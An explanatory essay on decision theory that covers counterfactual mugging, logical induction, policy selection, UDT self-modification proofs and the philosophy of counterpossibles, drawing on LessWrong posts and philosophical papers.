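Garrabrant's card game, which LessWrong lists as a variant of counterfactual mugging, has the same structure but doesn't require imagining a change to mathematics. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who knows how she thinks but cannot see her. Bob states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. She then loses an average of 50 cents a game, compared with 25 cents if she never shows her card. When Alice draws a low card and hides it, she therefore loses 25 cents that she could have kept by showing it, under a policy that benefits her only when she draws a high card.

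The cards could instead come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows from its starting number. Which card Alice draws is then a mathematical fact. Bob only has to know Alice's strategy and be unable to compute the output himself, and he does not have to imagine that the program gave a different output.

### Paying whichever way the coin falls

In counterfactual mugging, the agent who is asked for money always loses by paying. Chris Leong and Slepnev independently devised a version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which she does not. As LessWrong describes it, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid if told the opposite result.

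| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Whichever way the coin falls, someone who always pays gets $9,900 and someone who never pays gets nothing. Leong takes this to show that an agent should not consider only the outcome she knows is actual, because doing so leaves her worse off in that outcome.

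Leong's *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* turns the reward into a penalty. The predictor forecasts what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way and seals the forecast in an envelope. It then tells her the result and the rules and asks for $1. If it forecast that she would have refused, it does a million dollars' worth of damage to her. Anyone who would refuse either way suffers the damage, because the predictor forecasts the refusal correctly. That includes one commenter who was happy to refuse because the other outcome does not exist, since the damage depends only on the forecast already in the envelope.

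This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that facts about unreal situations can't affect real ones, but a weaker argument for paying the original mugger. If the agent reasons the same way about heads and tails, her paying on heads is strong evidence that she would have paid on tails. She can then pay for her own benefit in the actual world, just as she would cooperate with a psychological twin. The original mugger offers no such benefit to an agent who has seen tails. Asking for $100 on heads and $200 on tails would loosen the link between the two choices. But if she treats her choice on tails as settled separately, paying on heads just costs her $100, as the table shows, and a causal decision theorist will refuse. Refusers are certain to do worse, but two-boxers already accept the same result in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor.

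The comparison between payers and refusers still holds when the problem uses a digit of pi, even if the digit could not have had the other parity. Suppose the digit is even. The predictor tells the agent this, asks for $100, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would pay if told the digit was odd. It can make this prediction by running the agent's program on that false message. In the actual world, an agent who always pays gets $9,900 and one who never pays gets nothing.

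But always paying may no longer be the best rule. If the predictor doesn't interfere with her calculation, the agent can check the digit and pay only when the message is false. The message is false only in the simulation, so the predictor forecasts that she would pay, and she collects $10,000 without paying anything. The predictor can prevent this by falsifying her calculation along with the message. The simulated agent then finds nothing wrong and refuses to pay, so the real agent gets nothing, and always paying is again the best rule.

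Whichever predictor she faces, she chooses her rule because it affects a computation that the predictor actually runs, and she receives the money in the actual world. She can accept this reasoning and still refuse to pay the original mugger when the digit is even. Unless she suspects she is the simulation, paying that mugger can benefit only someone in a world where the digit is odd.

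## How much should an agent work out before it settles on a policy?

If the mugger's offer depends on a digit of pi, an agent can accept it only by ignoring what the digit is. She cannot ignore all of mathematics, because she needs some of it to understand the offer and to see that an even chance of $10,000 outweighs an even chance of losing $100. But if she uses everything she can calculate, she will calculate the digit and refuse. Most attempts at a compromise start from logical induction, in which an agent's mathematical opinions change from day to day. She can then choose her policy using an early day's opinions and act on it much later.

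### Prices on mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence of a formal language as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, which is also her probability for it, and has to buy or sell at that price. A slow deductive process proves more theorems every day. The traders are programs that place orders based on the date and all the prices so far.

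A reasoner who sets bad prices loses money. Suppose she always prices a share in "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then and has never risked more than that. Each later share costs 50 cents and pays a dollar, so the trader's profits grow without limit.

The general definition assigns a value to a trader's holdings on each day in every world consistent with the theorems published so far. A world is any assignment of truth and falsehood to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not", which means many of these worlds contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. A trader *exploits* the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work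 out its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable set of prices can always meet this criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it would not trade, so their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and posts such prices for it. This requires each trader's orders to change smoothly with the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would trade at every price. If its orders instead changed smoothly from buying to selling, there would be a price at which it did neither.

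A logical inductor, whose prices meet this criterion, learns patterns long before it can prove them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each new input, the inductor comes to assign a high probability to the output being one of those three numbers, before the program finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough earlier ones.

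*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty, but logical induction's guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the known bounds on how long the learning takes are poor, and that their algorithm has no method for choosing which questions to work on. Early on, its prices can be almost anything, which is a problem for an agent who wants to choose her policy then.

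### Choosing early and acting late

The algorithm in Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which gets the million from a weak predictor, uses the prices of two days. An agent who will act on day *n* chooses her policy on a much earlier day, *f*(*n*), where *f* is a slowly growing function such as the logarithm. With base-2 logarithms, an agent who acts on day 1,048,576 chooses her policy on day 20. Each policy is a program that takes all the prices of day *n* as input and returns an action.

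Write *m* for the early day *f*(*n*). On that day, she picks the policy *p* with the highest value of

E*ₘ*(U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and the policy used in problem *x* is *p*),

where E*ₘ* is the expected value at day *m*'s prices and U(*x*) is her utility in problem number *x*. The formula contains *x* because *n* itself may be so large that no trader has yet dealt in sentences that mention it. She therefore evaluates each policy for an unspecified problem whose early day is *m*, and leaves it to the policy to look at the real *n* later. She also tries out other policies now and then, as in *Predictable Exploration*, which is enough for her to learn to take the 10 and leave the 5.

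In a comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev pointed out that an agent who chooses early in this way could compute a digit when knowing it helps and disregard a digit when it does not. Suppose she faces two problems, each using a different distant digit of pi. In one, she bets on whether the digit is odd or even, winning $100 if right and losing $100 if wrong. In the other, she faces the mugging with its usual sums. If that digit is odd, the predictor rewards her only if her policy is to pay when it is even. On day *m*, she thinks each digit is equally likely to be odd or even, and she expects to know both by day *n*.

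| Policy, as she values it on day *m* | Bet | Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore both digits | $0 | $4,950 |
| Act on both digits | $100 | $0 |
| Act on the digit in the bet and ignore the one in the mugging | $100 | $4,950 |

She chooses the last policy. On day *n*, she looks up both digits, wins her bet, and hands the mugger $100 if the digit in that problem is even. She has not avoided learning anything. Demski explains that she can decide how to respond to each fact, so she doesn't have to sort facts into those to use and those to ignore.

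Policy selection also handles a blackmail case that has the same structure as Drescher's pi case. A predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money if and only if either a rare disaster is about to strike her or she would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that there will be no disaster. But on day *m* she sees that the disaster is equally likely whichever policy she picks, so she picks refusal.

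### When is early enough?

The worked example assumed that day *m* falls after she understands bets but before she knows the digits. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because nothing in it ensures this. If *f* grows too quickly, she already knows the mugger's digit when she chooses her policy, and she refuses to pay. If *f* grows too slowly, she chooses while the prices are still nearly arbitrary, and may commit to a terrible policy.

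There may be no clear boundary between choosing a policy too early and choosing it too late. Demski asks what an agent should do if the mugging depends on whether a large number is prime, since many quick checks bear on this without settling it. For example, suppose the predictor picks a random number of about a hundred digits. It asks for $100 if the number is composite, and pays $10,000 if the number is prime and the agent would have paid had it been composite. About one in 230 numbers that size is prime. The number in this case is composite, but it is not a multiple of 2 or 3.

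| What she has worked out so far | Probability that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its approximate size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| It is not even | 0.87% | −$12 |
| It is not a multiple of 3 either | 1.30% | $32 |
| It is composite | 0 | −$100 |

An agent refuses if it chooses at once, pays if it first does two easy divisions, and refuses if it finishes the calculation. It is hard to see why any one of these would be the right time to choose.

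Richard Ngo, a commenter, suggested adding another stage, in which the agent uses an even earlier day to decide how to use day *f*(*n*). Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on this problem, replied that more stages give more protection against learning too much, but also give more power to the agent at a stage when she knows very little. Soto thinks the general problem has no solution, because to know exactly which information to use, an agent must either have thought for a long time, and so have learned it already, or have been lucky in her starting opinions.

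The right moment to settle on a policy can also depend on how the problem is set up. In one of Demski's cases, a creator examines an agent's program and runs it only if it would plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist. If the agent chooses her policy before she can infer that she exists, she plants the flowers. If she starts out with sense data or with axioms about herself, she knows from the start that she exists, and no choice of *f* is early enough.

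In the bridge problem, choosing earlier only delays the failure. In Demski's version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as one of her random trials. However slowly *f* grows, day *f*(*n*) is eventually late enough for her to have found the proof from Löb's theorem, and from then on she crosses only in random trials. Paul Christiano doubted that the argument works, and Demski agreed that it needed more checking.

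### Knowing the digit without seeing a theorem

Another way to keep the agent ignorant is to never show her inductor any theorems. The result is a *universal inductor*, which assigns probabilities to endless strings of 0s and 1s without assuming that they mean anything. If the strings encode the truth and falsehood of sentences, the agent can learn about a mathematical theory by conditioning on its theorems. It seems she could then choose a policy first and learn the mathematics afterwards.

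Diffractor tested this in *Doubts about Updatelessness*. The agent uses a universal inductor's limiting probabilities, and she has seen a long initial run of the binary digits of pi. The mugging concerns a much later digit. If that digit is 0, the predictor asks her for $1. If it is 1, the predictor pays her $2, provided that she would have paid the $1 had it been 0.

A short program generates the digits of pi, so their whole sequence has a reasonably high probability. A sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe and is much less probable. After a long enough run of digits, she is nearly certain of the true next digit, although nobody has shown her a theorem about it. If it is 1, a policy of paying is worth almost $2 to her, so she adopts it. If it is 0, the policy would cost her almost a dollar, so she refuses. If she instead found 0 and 1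 equally likely, she would adopt the policy of paying in either case.

Diffractor notes that this is the best result the agent could have had, but an agent ignorant of the digit would behave differently. A universal inductor is uncertain about which sequence or theory it is dealing with, whereas the mugging requires uncertainty about the output of a known computation. The agent has no such uncertainty left by the time she chooses her policy.

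Stopping the universal inductor early would bring back the problem of when to stop. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* explains why the digit is hard to remove from an inductor that has run for longer. The inductor's probability for a distant digit starts near one half and moves towards 0 or 1 as its traders get more computing time. The inductor doesn't take the digit into account at any single step, so the digit can't be removed by leaving one step out. Querying a finished inductor for what it would have believed if the calculation had come out differently doesn't give a sensible answer either.

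Benson-Tilsen argues that the agent needs a "thin" prior. This prior must represent the consequences of policies and let the agent use later computations, but it must not absorb new mathematical facts merely because someone calculates its probabilities more precisely. Benson-Tilsen summarises the puzzle as "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" The answer may depend partly on human judgement rather than on mathematics alone.

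### Gains that come at no cost

An agent can sometimes make a good early choice without a perfect prior. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls cases where committing early helps the agent in her actual situation "all-upside", and cases like counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". In an all-upside case, committing early is better whatever probabilities she assigns, so she only has to recognise the better strategy. Whether to commit in a mixed-upside case depends on those probabilities, and it is unclear which ones she should use for mathematical facts.

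Demski thinks it may be best to handle the two kinds of case by different methods, with strong guarantees for the first and something weaker for the second. Policy selection doesn't separate them. An agent that chooses its policy early enough to gain the million from a weak predictor may also pay muggers over any digit it didn't know when it chose.

People disagree about how far an agent should go in the mixed cases. A commenter imagined a predictor who asks for $1 and explains that an agent who pays would have received $100 if the second prime had been 4. The second prime is 3, and hardly anyone would pay. The commenter first suggested that the agent should base her probabilities on how the predictor chose the question rather than on her own ignorance of primes. Demski objected that she would then pay $10 for the sake of a million in a world she had always thought incredibly unlikely, just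 because the predictor thought it likely. But if she knew that the predictor picked true and false statements equally often, she might pay even when the statement was obviously false, because paying would be part of a policy that does well on average.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, an earlier paper by Demski, bases the choice on this kind of average. The agent treats her problem as one of an endless series, such as muggings on successive digits of pi. She calculates how well each of a finite set of strategies would have done on average so far, and changes strategy only when another is ahead by more than a small margin. Demski proves that she eventually does as well as the best strategy in the set, to within that margin, if the averages converge and early mistakes have no permanent effect. The proof assumes a correct account of what each strategy would have earned.

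About half the digits of pi are odd, so always paying wins. But if the series contains only the muggings on even digits, refusing wins. An agent who faces an even digit is in the same position whichever series is used. Demski compares choosing a series to choosing a prior, and suggests taking the broader series when nothing favours the narrower one.

### Committing too soon

Waiting can put an agent at a disadvantage when it faces other agents. In *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024), Soto responds to the claim that superintelligent AI systems will avoid conflict by being updateless. His example is Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to press on or back down. Suppose a player gets 1 for pressing on while the other backs down, −1 for backing down while the other presses on, and −10 if both press on.

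A player who waits to see what the other does can always avoid the collision. But if the other player foresees this, they will press on and leave her with −1. She might do better to visibly commit to pressing on. If she starts out 95 per cent confident that the other player would then back down, committing is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. She also has a reason to commit before thinking further, since she might discover that the other player is going to press on, and she would then want to back down. If both players start out this confident, both commit immediately and both get −10.

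Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid learning anything, because she can respond to any information as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and called the description of agents as scared of information a caricature. But the earlier self still has to decide which later choices should depend on which information. This is hard because letting a choice depend on what the other player does helps in some situations and exposes the agent to exploitation in others. Agents with different starting opinions will decide this differently, and nothing ensures that their policies will be compatible.

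An agent's prior can include the belief that it leaves a great deal out, which might make her slower to commit. In the discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto replies that a prior has to end somewhere, and that it ends long before she knows enough to commit herself permanently. Soto also doesn't expect greater intelligence alone to remove the problem. As a Go player improves, she finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of herself. More intelligent agents will find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat.

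One commenter proposed that an agent should set aside her observations when she chooses a policy, but use everything she has calculated. Thinking would then never count against her, and two players in a hurry to commit would have less reason to stop thinking. Once she had worked out a digit of pi, she would refuse to pay in a mugging that depended on it, but the commenter was willing to accept that loss. Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, and worried that other agents would not respect it. The commenter thought whatever the agent computes internally could count as calculation. But the proposal also loses money outside the muggings, because an agent who uses every calculation will run a weak predictor's program, find out what it predicted, and take both boxes for only a thousand dollars.

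### Staying wrong about mathematics

Cole Wyeth's essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) raises a related objection that does not need a second player. Wyeth supports it with an argument rather than a theorem, starting from the premise that a prior is only a set of mistaken beliefs unless it reflects something about reality. An agent who updates can recover from a bad prior as evidence arrives, but one who keeps every commitment her earliest self would have made may never recover. If those commitments also rest on her earliest mathematical opinions, she may follow a foolish strategy forever because she was once wrong about mathematics.

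Wyeth's alternative is an EDT agent who chooses policies for the future using everything she knows now. She does well in Newcomb's problem if she anticipates it, which Wyeth thinks is all we can reasonably ask. She must also do some mathematics before she can conclude that she should bind herself, so her commitments should be better informed. Wyeth concedes that the danger returns if the agent can rewrite herself from the moment she begins to run, when she knows almost nothing. The agent may also change herself in a series of increasingly obscure ways, which makes the proposal hard to state as a single theory.

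### Trusting one's later choices

Slepnev argues that an agent should be fully updateless. An agent who foresees a mugging has reason to turn herself into one who pays. An intelligent agent that can rewrite itself will not keep a theory that recommends its own replacement, so Slepnev sees little point in studying such theories. Demski replied in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that nobody had yet proved that a UDT agent would not rewrite itself too.

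Demski and colleagues have since sketched three such proofs about two versions of Dai's theory. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, while one using UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to the observation it has received, and can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets her choice, and then chooses again, knowing each time which attempt she is on. She wins $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If she thinks her other choice has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, she should press red according to UDT 1.0.

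The proof that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite herself needs only a fairness assumption, that her utility depends on how she behaves and never on how she came to behave that way. Any policy that involves rewriting herself then has an equally good counterpart in which she acts the same way without the rewrite. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation has fixed all her responses in advance, so she never has to trust a later choice that she cannot foresee.

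Their first proof for UDT 1.0 adds an assumption that rules out failures like the one with the buttons, which comes close to assuming that the agent's choices are good. In the more ambitious proof, the agent knows only that her later self will follow UDT 1.0, not what it will choose. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes a single response, that her separate choices fit together, and that she values her later self's best choice at least as highly as if she already knew what it was. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens this assumption by allowing her estimate to fall short by an amount that shrinks to zero on average as she learns.

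The three proofs of 2025 use ordinary probabilities, so they do not cover an agent who is unsure of a digit of pi. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to be able to start from a terrible prior and still act on what she later works out, unless she has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a mugging that uses a biased coin, where every bias is equally likely at the start. The predictor shows her some practice tosses and then makes the toss that counts. It asks her for $10 if the coin lands heads, and pays her $100 on tails if she would have paid on heads.

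Suppose she sees 18 practice tosses all land heads. Her probability of heads on the next toss is now 19/20. If the predictor asks only what she would do after seeing those 18 heads, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so she should refuse. If the predictor instead averages over everything she might have seen in practice, she should pay regardless of what she saw. UDT gives both answers from the same prior, and it uses the practice tosses only when the predictor's reasoning takes them as given. An agent who could treat her calculations the way UDT treats the practice tosses would not have to pick a single day on which to stop thinking.

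It is not clear how to carry this over to mathematics, where nothing corresponds neatly to a practice toss. As an agent thinks, all her probabilities shift a little, so her "observation" would have to be the complete list of them. A sentence stating that list is much longer than any sentence she currently has a probability for. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that assigns sensible probabilities to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, it would support a similar theorem. Soto and Demski had already built a version of UDT on logical induction, but by Demski's account it was not very good, and it did not lead to a proof.

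## Does it make sense to ask what would follow if a mathematical fact were false?

A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. If an agent's decision function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so in every possible world. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that imagining it returning "defect" is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Under TDT and FDT, an agent must nevertheless imagine her decision function returning each option she will not take, so both theories depend on counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

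An agent might try to avoid the impossible supposition by imagining that she uses a different decision function, which she could have done. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecast the output of the function she actually uses. To make the forecast match her imagined choice, she must imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function treats it as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the original difficulty. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, similarly suggests supposing that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. That would work well enough with a predictor that examined her, because it would have examined an agent of that kind. It doesn't help her with a psychological twin, because the twin would be the same even if she were a different kind of person.

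### Why the standard theory makes every counterpossible true

On Stalnaker and Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the counterfactual is trivially true, whatever C is. For example, squaring the circle is an impossible geometrical construction, so on this theory it is true that if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019).

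Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson who wrote with Sandgren) defends this result in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. He argues that it follows from the basic approach rather than from a detail of Lewis's or Stalnaker's version.

1. A sentence corresponds to the set of possible worlds where it is true. The truth of "if A, then C" depends only on the set for A and the set for C.
2. Only the part of C's set that lies inside A's set matters, because the conditional is about what would hold if A did.
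3. If A is impossible, its set is empty, and so is the part of C's set that lies inside it. This is the same for every C, so all counterpossibles are true or all are false.
4. "If A, then A" should always be true, even when A is impossible. So all of them are true.

Step 3 alone makes the theory useless for comparing options. "If my function returned 'both boxes', I would get a thousand dollars" and "if my function returned 'both boxes', I would get a million" have the same truth value, and making both false would not help. Under the theory, impossible suppositions are also indistinguishable from one another. "3 × 7 is even" and "4 × 5 is odd" are true in the same possible worlds, namely none, so an agent who supposes one has in effect supposed the other.

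Williamson stresses that a counterpossible can be true without being trivial to know. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on his view, but Andrew Wiles could not have used it to shorten his proof of the theorem, because he would first have had to establish the conditional. Williamson compares such sentences to "every unicorn is a fish", which is true because there are no unicorns. He thinks we reject many of them only because we judge conditionals by a rule of thumb that is usually reliable but fails here. He may be right about English, but an agent choosing between options needs some of these conditionals to be false.

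The agent's reasoning need not rely on English conditionals, though. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the imagined outcome of an option as a tool for calculation, not as a claim about a possible world. Schwarz advises them to drop their claims about what English conditionals mean. A decision theory can therefore survive Williamson's argument, but it must then specify how the agent should work out these imagined outcomes.

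### Impossible worlds

Many philosophers think that some counterpossibles are false. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) uses an example that goes back to Daniel Nolan, the claim that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. This is surely false, since they would never have heard of it. To get this result, Berto and colleagues keep the standard theory but add impossible worlds, where contradictions or mathematical falsehoods can be true. Many philosophers think of these worlds as just sets of sentences. In the closest worlds where Hobbes squares the circle, the children don't care, so the claim is false.

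The answer now depends on which impossible worlds are close, as a simple arithmetic example shows. Let D be "3 × 7 is odd", which is true, and let E be "4 × 5 is odd", which is false. The sum of two whole numbers is odd when exactly one of them is odd, so D xor E amounts to "the sum of the two products is odd", which is true because the sum is 41. The letters match those of the pi case, where D was "the simulated agent takes one box" and E was "the digit is zero".

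| | D: 3 × 7 is odd | E: 4 × 5 is odd | D xor E: the sum is odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual arithmetic | true | false | true |
| Vary D, hold E fixed | false | false | false |
| Vary D, hold D xor E fixed | false | true | true |

Both of the altered rows are consistent with the rule about odd sums, and each contains two arithmetical errors. Both are therefore logically possible if we require consistency only with that rule, but neither is if we also require consistency with the multiplication tables. Most people would say that if 3 × 7 were even, the sum would be even too and 4 × 5 would stay the same, but there is no logical reason to prefer that answer.

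Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed a rule for closeness, which Williamson quotes. One impossible world is closer than another if fewer of its sentences conflict with the relevant background facts, which the context holds fixed. If they tie, the closer world is the one that preserves more of the implications a speaker could work out by reasoning alone. Suppose the background facts include that 4 × 5 is even but not that the sum is odd. Then the row that holds E fixed is closer. If they include that the sum is odd but not that 4 × 5 is even, the other row is closer. If they include both, a world outside the table is closer than either row. In that world both products are even and their sum is odd, which is allowed because a set of sentences can break the rule that two even numbers have an even sum.

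Williamson doubts that counting sentences gives a useful measure when each world may contain infinitely many of them. *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, a paper devoted to the proposal, derives a counterintuitive result from it. A simpler obstacle for decision theory is that the rule cannot rank any worlds without a list of facts to hold fixed, and the agent was trying to find that list.

Ordinary counterfactuals raise a similar problem, which Nelson Goodman described in 1947. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an unstruck match in a dark room. When we say the match would have lit if struck, we hold fixed the oxygen in the room but not the darkness, although both are logically compatible with striking the match. Goodman considered holding fixed whatever would still be the case if the match had been struck, but saw that this is circular. We can at least rely on what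 we know about how fires start when we reason about the match, but it is much less clear what we could rely on for a counterfactual about 3 × 7.

### What mathematicians do

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The discussion in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* includes the example of mathematicians who believed that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. They treated this implication very differently from "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem", which is just as valid in formal logic.

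These mathematicians did not know whether what they were supposing was false. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the Riemann hypothesis, which had no proof when they wrote. A mathematician without a proof could assign some probability to its being false and ask what else would then be likely. Anyone who is certain of a mathematical statement assigns its negation a probability of zero, and so can no longer use ordinary conditional probability to reason about what would follow if the statement were false. A deliberating agent is more like the mathematician without a proof, since she doesn't yet know what her function will return. But she may be nearly certain, or may work it out before she acts, and FDT still requires her to evaluate the option she is going to reject.

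Even when the agent is unsure, reasoning as one does about a conjecture may lead her to use the wrong kind of "if". Suppose the police had narrowed Kennedy's possible killers to Oswald and a man called Jones. An investigator might then say, "If Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to illustrate the *epistemic* reading of a counterfactual, on which it is about the evidence. Read that way, the remark is true, although Jones would not have shot anyone if Oswald had stayed at home. Barbara Vetter argues that counterpossibles can be false only on the epistemic reading. If she is right, FDT has a problem, because on that reading an agent who sees the million in the pi case should say that the digit would be zero if she took both boxes, which Drescher thought obviously wrong.

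Soares and Fallenstein give a better example for FDT in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. They consider the statement P = NP, which says roughly that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P were equal to NP, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. Soares and Fallenstein think this would still seem correct after someone had proved that P and NP are different. If so, people can reason sensibly about what they know to be mathematically false, and this reasoning is not about their evidence. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the task is possible, but it doesn't show how to do it. Soares and Fallenstein also note that, in a purely formal sense, no consequence of a falsehood is more valid than any other.

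Schwarz uses the way mathematicians reason to argue for the opposite conclusion. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together, add one, and derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, however absurd. If an FDT agent did the same, she could derive that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing, but also that it would hold a million dollars and that it would hold a round square.

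Schwarz also worries that the agent's probabilities break the usual laws. While she supposes that her algorithm gives an output it doesn't actually give, she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem, which derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, also applies to FDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes probabilities that obey the usual laws. Logical induction partly answers this worry, because it gives useful probabilities to an agent who hasn't yet noticed everything her beliefs imply. But conditioning a logical inductor on an option gives only an evidential conditional, which treats the option as evidence about the digit of pi and so lets the digit vary with the option.

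Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares bring a similar charge against CDT, namely that it asks the agent to imagine her body acting differently while her decision function returns the same output. He denies that CDT requires this. When we ask what would happen if the agent took one box, he says, we imagine that her decision function returned "one box". A causal decision theorist can do this with a possible world in which the agent's brain works slightly differently, as in Lewis's small miracles. FDT can't, because it asks about the function itself and not about which function her brain computes.

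The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* replies to Schwarz by trying to use the contradictions to rule out options. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, the agent can derive a contradiction from supposing that it recommends two-boxing, but not from supposing that it recommends one-boxing. So she could discard every option that lets her prove 0 = 1 and keep the rest. The post presents this as speculation, partly because FDT has no complete formal system to search for such proofs, and because failing to prove that an option is consistent does not show that it is inconsistent.

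A bad decision would also satisfy the proposal as easily as a good one. The agent that finds a spurious proof does take the 5, so supposing that it takes the 5 leads to no contradiction. Supposing that it takes the 10 does lead to one, but only because the agent's program rejects the 10. A commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* quotes Soares as saying that an agent evaluates its options in order to make it contradictory for its algorithm to return a worse one. If so, the agent has to compare the options before it can know which of them is contradictory.

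### Searching for proofs

Proof-based UDT, one of the formal methods that Soares and Fallenstein describe, replaces counterpossibles with ordinary logical conditionals. Like the agent who could run the weak predictor's program, an agent using this method considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. It takes the first action for which Peano arithmetic proves "if my program returns this action, the environment produces this outcome".

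Soares and Fallenstein apply the method to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. An agent gets 3 if it defects while the other cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while the other defects. The agent first looks for a proof that cooperating or defecting yields 3 and finds none, because the other agent will make the same choice. It then looks for a proof that cooperating yields 2, finds one, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told that its opponent is a copy or where the copy is. The search also accounts for an opponent whose program is written differently, as long as the two programs always agree and the system can prove it.

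Proof search requires an oracle like the one Slepnev used, and it gives no guidance when the agent cannot prove what an action leads to, as when the outcome is partly random. It also fails once the formal system can prove which actions a program rejects, as the program that always outputs "Low" showed. The method works by keeping the agent's output unsettled within the formal system, so that no proof has to start from a supposition the system can refute. It therefore does not explain what would follow from a known mathematical falsehood.

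This gives the agent a reason to treat D and E differently in the pi case. Peano arithmetic can prove what the digit is by a long calculation, so the digit stays the same whichever action the agent considers. It can't prove what the agent will do, so D varies, and D xor E varies with it. The agent must not take the visible million as a premise, or it could again infer the digit from its choice. But this works only if the agent is powerful enough to prove what the digit is. Drescher's agent can't prove the digit or her own action, so for her this doesn't distinguish D from E.

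### Arrows between mathematical facts

The other formal method uses a graph. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) builds one for TDT as Yudkowsky did for the two calculators, with arrows from mathematical facts to the physical processes that compute them. The output of the agent's algorithm is one of these facts, and the agent performs surgery on its node. These arrows are easy enough to understand, since a working calculator would display something else if 3 × 7 came to something else.

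An agent facing an exact copy of herself needs only arrows of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that agents will never have to evaluate counterpossibles in general, only narrow questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output. But Soares and Fallenstein point to algorithms that neither run nor refer to the agent's algorithm, such as those of other agents who rely on a rough model of her behavior. To work out how these would change, she needs arrows from one mathematical fact to another, and it is hard to say what such an arrow would mean.

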